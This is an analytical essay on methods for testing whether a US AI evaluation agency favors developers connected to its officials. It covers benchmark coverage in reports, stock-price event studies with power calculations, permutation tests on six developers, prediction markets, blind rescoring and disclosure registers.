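Two of the center's reports on Chinese models each count as one published evaluation, but they differ greatly in size. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covered 19 benchmarks, or sets of tests. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two, both about hacking.

### Measuring the quality of oversight

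The number of days of access an agency gets before a release depends on what counts as a release. The June order gives the government up to 30 days before a model goes to "trusted partners", who may get it well before the public does. If the government receives a model on March 1, the partners on March 31 and the public on June 1, the government gets 30 days by one definition and 92 by the other. Anthropic gave Mythos to a limited group months before it released a public version, so this choice would matter in practice. A study should record both figures and the kind of access the agency had. Developers often give the center versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets it see what a model could do if someone got around its protections. The center may learn more from ten days with such a version than from 30 with the public one.

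The share of findings that developers act on is closer to what oversight is for. If an agency reports 20 serious flaws and the developer fixes 12 before release, the share is 60 percent. An agency can raise this share by reporting only flaws that are easy to fix, so someone outside the agency should judge how serious each one is. Public evidence is limited. According to Transformer, the reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable both credit the UK AI Security Institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. The center may have found fewer flaws, or the companies may not have credited it. The British institute has more than three times the center's staff, so a difference in results may have nothing to do with insiders.

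When an agency drops tests from its evaluations, its priorities may have changed, which a count of reports would not show. The table compares five of the center's reports on Chinese models, including NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. Each benchmark count is the number of benchmarks described in that report.

| Model and date of report | Benchmarks | Resistance to hijacking | Safeguards against misuse | Chinese government propaganda |
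|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models, September 2025 | 19 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | 9 | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 9 | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2 | No | In hacking tests only | No |

The center tested for propaganda in its first two reports but not in the next three. Ro Khanna asked Lutnick about this in August, in the letter published by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, and pointed out that the administration had told the center in its own AI plan to examine Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. The June order cannot be the original cause, because the test was already missing from the May 1 report. Fall's arrival doesn't easily explain the change either, because the center ran that evaluation in April and Fall took over only late that month. The center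 also dropped its tests for hijacking and misuse and later restored them, so a researcher comparing two reports could find either a loss or a gain, depending on which two they chose.

An agency may have good reasons to leave out a test. The center said it could run only some of its tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted, and it published the results a week after the model came out. Researchers also have to decide whether a missing test matters for safety. Someone worried about cyberattacks may not mind the lack of a propaganda test. The fairest approach is to list the essential tests before reading the reports, then count how many each evaluation leaves out.

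Scores can also change when officials' priorities do not. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in the center's early July report and 24 percent in the joint British and American report two weeks later. A researcher who saw a similar shift after an insider arrived would need to rule out a change in the test setup before attributing it to leniency.

Independence of publication depends on who decides whether the public learns of a result. A simple scale could give an evaluation no points if nobody publishes the result, one if only the developer describes it, two if the agency publishes it after other officials approve, and three if the agency publishes on a schedule it sets. Most of the center's 40 or more evaluations would get no points, and its work on Anthropic's safeguards would get one. The delay between finishing an evaluation and releasing it is also informative. The center finished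 its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and released it nine days later, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A study should calculate scores and delays separately for American and foreign developers, because a combined average would hide the difference between the two groups, which matters most.

Publishing a detailed account of a flaw can help attackers before the developer fixes it. The center could still publish the developer's name, the date, the list of tests and a broad result. Its reports on Chinese models already describe hacking abilities at that level of detail.

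Researchers can also compare an agency's results with the developer's claims. DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while the center's put it level with one about eight months old. The center had chosen its tests before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look bad. If an insider joined an agency and its results then moved closer to developers' claims only for firms connected to that person, that would be a warning sign. Those firms might instead have become more honest, so the researcher would need someone else's results for the same models. The British institute, UK AISI, sometimes supplies them. Its analysis found GLM-5.2 about equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, which matches the center's finding, and equal to the older Opus 4.5 on longer ones.

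## A worked study of an AI agency

Four recent studies measure how share prices respond to AI policy or AI news, including a ban, a draft law, press coverage and product launches. None examines officials' careers, but each is relevant to designing a study that does.

The largest effect comes from Italy, which banned ChatGPT on March 31, 2023. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. According to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a summary by the investment firm Mirova, Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 percent during the ban. That is more than ten times the average gain after a Pentagon appointment, but it built up over the whole ban rather than in one day. The ban also counts statistically as a single event because it reached every Italian company on the same date. Other bad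 news for Italian technology users that month would therefore look like an effect of the ban.

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), from the International Monetary Fund, is an event study of the EU's April 2021 proposal for its AI Act. Companies that combined a deep presence in the EU with fast hiring of AI staff earned higher returns when the proposal came out. The effect was stronger for companies with high-risk AI or earlier compliance experience, and neither size nor lobbying explained it. Investors can therefore welcome strict rules for a company that is ready to meet them. If a developer's shares rise when its former employee takes office, investors may expect either leniency or rules that suit the developer better than its rivals.

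*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses financial news to build several measures of AI risk. One tracks coverage of AI policy and peaks around executive orders, state laws and voluntary safety commitments. Stocks that move with this measure later earned higher returns, perhaps because the measure reflects how clear AI policy is. An appointment can also make policy clearer, which would lift many AI stocks, so a test for favoritism has to compare connected developers with unconnected ones on the same day.

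### The claim and the list

This study tests the claim that an AI agency treats a developer more leniently, relative to other developers over the same period, while an official with a tie to that developer can influence the agency's decisions. The claim is about favoritism, so evidence that an official went easier on every developer would not support it, even if oversight suffered badly.

Researchers should publish the plan and the list of ties before they look at any outcome. The list covers everyone the government selected, from the start of 2024, for these posts: the testing center's leaders and senior technical staff, the White House AI advisers, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the FTC's commissioners, and the officials who decide on export controls. It includes people who, like Collin Burns, lost the job almost at once.

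Six developers are enough to begin with. They are Meta and the five that have testing agreements with the center (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI). Pairing each of the ten officials coded earlier with each developer gives 60 pairs. Under the narrow rule, which counts only past jobs at companies that build AI models, 3 pairs have a tie. Under the broad rule, at least 8 do. Each official's comparison group is the developers to which that official has no tie, plus companies that AI policy affects but that do not compete with the developers, such as chipmakers.

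The plan should name one main outcome for each kind of evidence, because a researcher who tests five unrelated outcomes at the 5 percent level has a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵). The plan should also state in advance how to interpret the results.

| Evidence | Counts for favoritism | Counts against | Settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices when the public learns of the appointment | The connected developer gains and its rivals do not | The average gain is near zero, and the margin of error excludes 0.8 percent | The margin of error includes both zero and 0.8 percent |
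| Restrictive actions, such as export controls or delayed releases | They become rarer for connected developers only | They stay as common for connected developers as for others | The change began before the appointment |
| Safety scores in evaluations | Officials score connected developers' models more favorably than outside experts do, and only theirs | Officials and experts differ equally for all developers | The experts can tell whose model they are scoring |

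A tie to a company that the government is fighting may hurt that company. The plan should list such conflicts, with dates, so that nobody can claim afterwards that the theory had predicted harsh treatment.

### How many appointments the stock-price test needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of a stock's daily abnormal return, and δ the true average effect of an appointment. An average over n independent events has a standard error of σ/√n. To pass a 5 percent test, the estimate must lie 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80 percent of the time, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors out, which makes 2.8 altogether. The number of events needed is therefore

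n = (2.8 × σ / δ)².

With σ at 2 percent and an effect of 0.8 percent, about the size in the Pentagon data, a study needs n = (5.6 / 0.8)² = 49 events. The number of events needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so an effect one-eighth as large needs 64 times as many. The last column of the table assumes about 6.2 appointments per usable event, based on the Pentagon data, where Luechinger and Moser got 85 usable events from 527 appointments.

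| True effect | Value at a company worth $3 trillion | Events needed | Appointments needed at the Pentagon's yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | $24 billion | 49 | about 300 |
| 0.4% | $12 billion | 196 | about 1,200 |
| 0.1% | $3 billion | 3,136 | about 19,400 |

An effect worth $3 billion to one company is large, but no government will ever make enough AI appointments for this method to detect it.

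The ten officials coded earlier provide almost no events. Paul Christiano and Burns had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company was publicly traded when the government chose the two officials. David Sacks had shares in Meta, which is publicly traded, but if investors first learned of those shares from the White House memo of June 2025, they learned at the same time that he was selling them.

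The smallest effect that the test could reliably detect from a single event is 5.6 percent. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives OpenAI's value as $852 billion, so an effect of that size would be about $48 billion. A flat share price on one day is therefore no evidence against favoritism. Even if the measured average effect were exactly zero, researchers would need 25 events for the margin of error to exclude a true effect of 0.8 percent.

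Appointments announced on the same day provide less evidence than the same number announced separately. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named five new leaders of the testing center in one press release. If all five had come from the same listed developer, they would have counted as one event, because its shares would have moved only once. If they had come from five different developers, other news affecting AI stocks that day would still have influenced all five returns. The formula that discounts repeated votes by the same FCC commissioner applies here too. If any two of the returns have a correlation of 0.4, five same-day announcements are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.4), or about 1.9 independent ones. Fifty appointments in ten batches of five would be equivalent to about 19, and the smallest detectable effect would be 1.3 percent instead of 0.8. Researchers can avoid overcounting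 by treating each day as one event and measuring the gap in returns between connected and unconnected developers on that day.

The study has to exclude days around major AI model releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares the stocks most and least exposed to AI around major model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and finds that the gap in their returns widens. The estimated effect of an appointment on a release day would include that movement. If each of the five companies released four major models a year, dropping the day of each release and the day after would remove up to 40 of about 250 trading days, and with them up to about 16 percent of the events.

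AI stocks also differ in volatility. Luechinger and Moser repeated their test after dividing each abnormal return by the stock's usual volatility, so that more volatile stocks counted for less. An AI study would need the same adjustment for newly listed developers. At a daily standard deviation of 4 percent, the number of events needed rises from 49 to 196.

### Developers without listed shares

Of the six developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI mainly build AI models, and none of the three had listed shares before June 2026. Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had long been listed, but they earn most of their money from other businesses. Then SpaceX, which had recently merged with xAI, raised $75 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), according to Ruwitch (2026), *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut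 after record IPO* put Anthropic's November IPO at $81.3 billion.

In June, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public. Its finance chief told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held (Dina 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September, Sam Altman ruled out going public in 2026, citing the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

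The market model needs a record of how a stock normally moves, so a newly listed company is not usable straight away. The Geithner study used 250 trading days ending 30 days before the event, and the table applies the same rule.

| Developer | Listed shares in early December 2026 | First appointment the market model could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Alphabet | Any |
| Microsoft | Yes | Any |
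| Meta | Yes | Any |
| xAI | Yes, through SpaceX, since June 12, 2026 | Late July 2027 |
| Anthropic | Yes, since November 19, 2026 | Around the start of 2028 |
| OpenAI | No | About 13 months after it lists |

By December 4, Anthropic's shares had traded on 11 days. They closed the first day just over $97, 17 percent above the $83 offer price that Anthropic (2026) had announced the night before, while US indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). This record does not establish what an ordinary trading day looks like.

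Researchers can skip the stock's past returns and simply subtract the market's return from the stock's return, which assumes that the stock moves one for one with the market. This shortcut fails for volatile stocks. If a developer's shares usually move twice as far as the market and the market drops 3 percent on the day of an appointment, the shortcut gives an abnormal return of −3 percent even if the appointment had no effect.

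On June 12, 2026, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its harshest known action against a developer. GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* reports that the controls technically applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone's access to Fable to be sure of complying. The share prices that might have measured the effect were missing, because Anthropic had no listed shares and xAI, a rival that might have gained, belonged to SpaceX, whose shares were due to start trading that same day (Ruwitch (2026), in *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*).

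A researcher needs a substitute for public share prices when studying OpenAI, or the other companies in the years before they listed. Shares in private companies are sometimes sold, usually among employees and investors and often only with the company's permission. If a sale takes place every ten trading days, each price change contains ten days of news. Its standard deviation is then 2 × √10 = 6.3 percent, so detecting an effect of 0.8 percent takes 490 events instead of 49. The buyers and sellers also change from one sale to the next, so part of the movement in price reflects who was trading.

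Listed investors' shares are a poor substitute for a developer's own, because they reflect only a small part of its gains. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of a developer worth $800 billion. The stake is 6.7 percent of the investor's value, so a gain of 0.8 percent at the developer lifts the investor's shares by 0.053 percent, and the test needs about 11,000 events. The same dilution affects xAI inside SpaceX and DeepMind inside Alphabet. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and also one of the six developers, so a study cannot use its shares both as a stand-in for OpenAI and as an unconnected comparison.

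Suppliers, such as chipmakers, sell to nearly all developers. Their share prices may show whether investors expect an appointee to help the whole industry, but not which developer they expect the appointee to favor.

Prediction markets are the most promising substitute. Koch and colleagues used them to correct for anticipated appointments, but traders could also bet on the agency's decision itself. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the Commerce Department restricts a developer's next model by the end of the year falls from 30 cents to 24 when the department appoints one of the developer's former employees. Traders then think the appointment has cut the chance of a restriction by 6 percentage points. This would measure expected leniency more directly than any share price, and it would work for an unlisted company. But someone has to open the contract before the appointment and enough money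 has to trade in it, which may not happen for a post as obscure as director of a testing center. One official with inside knowledge could also move a thin market.

### Six developers, fifteen pairs

Researchers can study restrictive actions for all six developers because doing so does not require share prices. The usual formulas for statistical significance are unreliable with so few developers, but an exact permutation test does not use them. It goes through every way the ties could have been distributed among the developers and counts how many would look at least as suspicious as the actual one.

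Suppose two of the six developers have a tie to the official in charge, and researchers rank all six from most to least leniently treated. There are 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 possible pairs. If ties make no difference to treatment, each pair is equally likely to be the connected one.

| Ranks of the two connected developers | Pairs at least this lopsided | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 1 of 15 | 6.7% |
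| 1st and 3rd | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| 1st and 4th, or 2nd and 3rd | 4 of 15 | 26.7% |

The most lopsided result possible has a 1 in 15 probability of arising by chance, so the test cannot reach significance at the 5 percent level, even if an agency openly favors both connected developers over the other four every time.

In the public record for 2026, three of the federal actions described earlier fell on Anthropic (the export controls, the supply chain declaration and an FTC subpoena), two on OpenAI (a delayed release and a subpoena), and none on the other four developers. Sacks had held shares in xAI and Meta, both among those four. But 6 of the 15 possible pairs of developers come from that group, so a pair picked at random would have a 40 percent chance of facing no actions. Most of the actions also came after Sacks had left his post. Burns had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two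 developers that faced any actions. A random pair would match that pattern with a probability of 1 in 15. The pattern is the opposite of what favoritism would produce, but Burns never had time to decide anything.

Adding a seventh developer would raise the number of pairs to 21 and lower the smallest possible probability to 4.8 percent. But if the agency has never examined that developer, its clean record is not evidence about leniency, and the result would be significant only because the list was longer. The test also assumes that every pair of developers was equally likely to have had the ties. Large developers employ more people who might enter government and also draw more attention from regulators, so a low probability would rule out luck but not a common cause such as size.

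### What pooling buys

Researchers can combine several settings (agencies, countries or periods), each with its own connected developers. They add the ranks of the two connected developers in each setting, which gives 3 if these came first and second, and then add these sums across settings. The table gives the exact results for six developers with two connected in each setting.

| Independent settings | Possible combinations of pairs | Highest rank total that passes a 5% test | Average rank of a connected developer at that total | Probability by chance |
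|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | None | None | 6.7% at best |
| 2 | 225 | 8 | 2.0 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 3,375 | 14 | 2.3 | 4.1% |

Without favoritism, the average rank would be 3.5. A second setting makes it possible to pass the test, and with a third, a clear but far from perfect pattern can pass.

The gain from pooling depends on the settings being independent, which they rarely are. American, British and European agencies look at the same developers and often at the same models, so if one developer builds safer models, all three agencies will treat it mildly. If the same two developers have the ties in every country, the ties could have fallen in only 15 ways, not 3,375, and three perfect results would be no more convincing than one. Pooling helps when the connected developers differ. Christiano had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Sacks had ties to xAI and Meta, so pooling their cases would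 be more informative than pooling those of two officials from the same developer.

Pooling data across years instead of countries keeps the agency constant but mixes friendly and hostile governments, whose opposite effects on connected developers can cancel out. Pooling data across agencies mixes different powers, because the EU AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model, while the American testing center can at most find fault with one. Ranking developers within each agency avoids combining fines with test scores, but the result then describes ties in general and may not hold for any single agency.

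### Evidence from single decisions

When there are too few officials for a statistical comparison, researchers can examine each official's actions more closely. They should choose which decision to study before they know what the documents contain. The decision to lift the export controls after two weeks is a good candidate because there are two rival accounts of it. One is that Anthropic's new safeguards satisfied the testing center, and the other is that senior officials pressed for a reopening.

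Before opening the files, researchers write down what each account implies they should find, and how likely each document would be if the account were true. Suppose they give favoritism a 20 percent chance. They judge that a message from the company to its former employee, sent shortly before the decision, would turn up in 60 percent of cases of favoritism and in 10 percent of other cases. If they find one, they multiply the odds of 1 to 4 by 0.6 / 0.1 and get 6 to 4, a probability of 60 percent. If they search and find none, they multiply the odds by 0.4 / 0.9, and the probability falls to 10 percent. The numbers are judgments, but writing them down keeps researchers from reading every document as proof of what they already believed. The method depends on how complete the archive is, and in the Air Force's C-130 competition the contracting officer had told evaluators to delete parts of the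 record.

Drafts allow a cleaner comparison, because an official who arrives after a draft is written cannot have shaped it. A researcher would list the tests and requirements in the last draft before the appointment, mark those that the final text weakened or removed, and do the same for documents in which the leadership did not change. For example, the testing center has published a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, and in November it still had no permanent director. If a director arrives from a developer before the document is final, a researcher could compare the draft with the final version. Drafts also change for good reasons, so the researcher would need the comments and internal notes that explain each change.

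Blind rescoring checks the judgments made within an evaluation. The agency removes the names of the developer and the evaluators from its raw test results and has outside experts score them again. Suppose an insider has led eight evaluations of a former employer's models. If the insider were no more lenient than the experts, the two would be equally likely to give the more lenient score in each evaluation, and the chance that the insider was more lenient in at least seven of the eight would be 9/256, or 3.5 percent. Eight evaluations of one developer can therefore be enough for a statistically significant result, even though six developers are too few.

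The experts should also score models from unconnected developers, in case the insider is generous to everybody. They should guess which developer made each model, and if they are right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed. Repeated tests of successive versions of one model are not fully independent, so the 3.5 percent figure is too optimistic. Rescoring cannot detect favoritism in the choice of tests, because the experts see only the tests that the agency ran. Experts who know enough to do the work may also have ties of their own, and the list of ties should include them.

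Published recusals would let researchers compare how an agency treats an official's recent employer during and after the recusal. If the agency becomes more lenient towards that company in month 13, when the usual one-year recusal ends, and towards no other company, politics or a change in the company would not easily explain the timing. Few AI officials have stayed in office that long. Waivers would also have to be public, because they can end a recusal early. Luechinger and Moser describe how Donald Winter, who had come from the defense company Northrop Grumman, received waivers as Secretary of the Navy that let him take part in decisions about the company.

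Meeting logs show who had access and when. Winter had private lunches with the chief executives of Northrop Grumman and some other defense companies. A log of only the Northrop lunch would suggest favoritism, but a complete log would make it look more ordinary. Developers that give an agency early access to their models will meet its staff often for technical reasons, so researchers should count meetings with decision-makers in the weeks before a decision. People can also avoid being logged by using the telephone.

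### What disclosure would change

Better disclosure would solve the problems that come from secrecy, but several of the obstacles have other causes.

| Obstacle | Would disclosure remove it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody outside knows what shares technical staff hold | Yes, if the agency published holdings in dollar ranges |
| The official on paper may not have made the decision | Mostly, if each decision named the people who made it and anyone who gave instructions |
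| The number of evaluations and their dates are secret | Yes, with a register of every evaluation, its developer, its start and end, and the tests used |
| Favors passed on by word of mouth | Only partly |
| Six developers and a handful of officials | No |
| Governments choose officials for their views and drop those with the wrong ties | No, though a list of withdrawn candidates would reveal some of it |
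| Rivals are the only comparison firms | No |
| People disagree about what good oversight is | No |

The register would help most, because it supplies the denominator for every rate. It need not help attackers, since an agency could announce each evaluation at once and hold back the findings until the developer had fixed the flaws, or show them only to researchers with a security clearance. Naming officials is a more serious problem. Officials who know that outsiders will examine each of their decisions about a former employer may treat that employer harshly to protect themselves, and a study would then measure the effect of being watched along with the effect of the tie.

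An agency can assign its work at random, even though its appointments won't be random however open it is about them. It could draw lots to decide whether a team of insiders or a team of outsiders tested each new model, and tell both teams to follow the same written plan. The two teams would then face the same mix of developers. Recusal rules would have to allow this. If the agency did not want a developer's former employee to decide the outcome, it could have both teams test the model, use only the outsiders' result, and keep the insiders' result for comparison.
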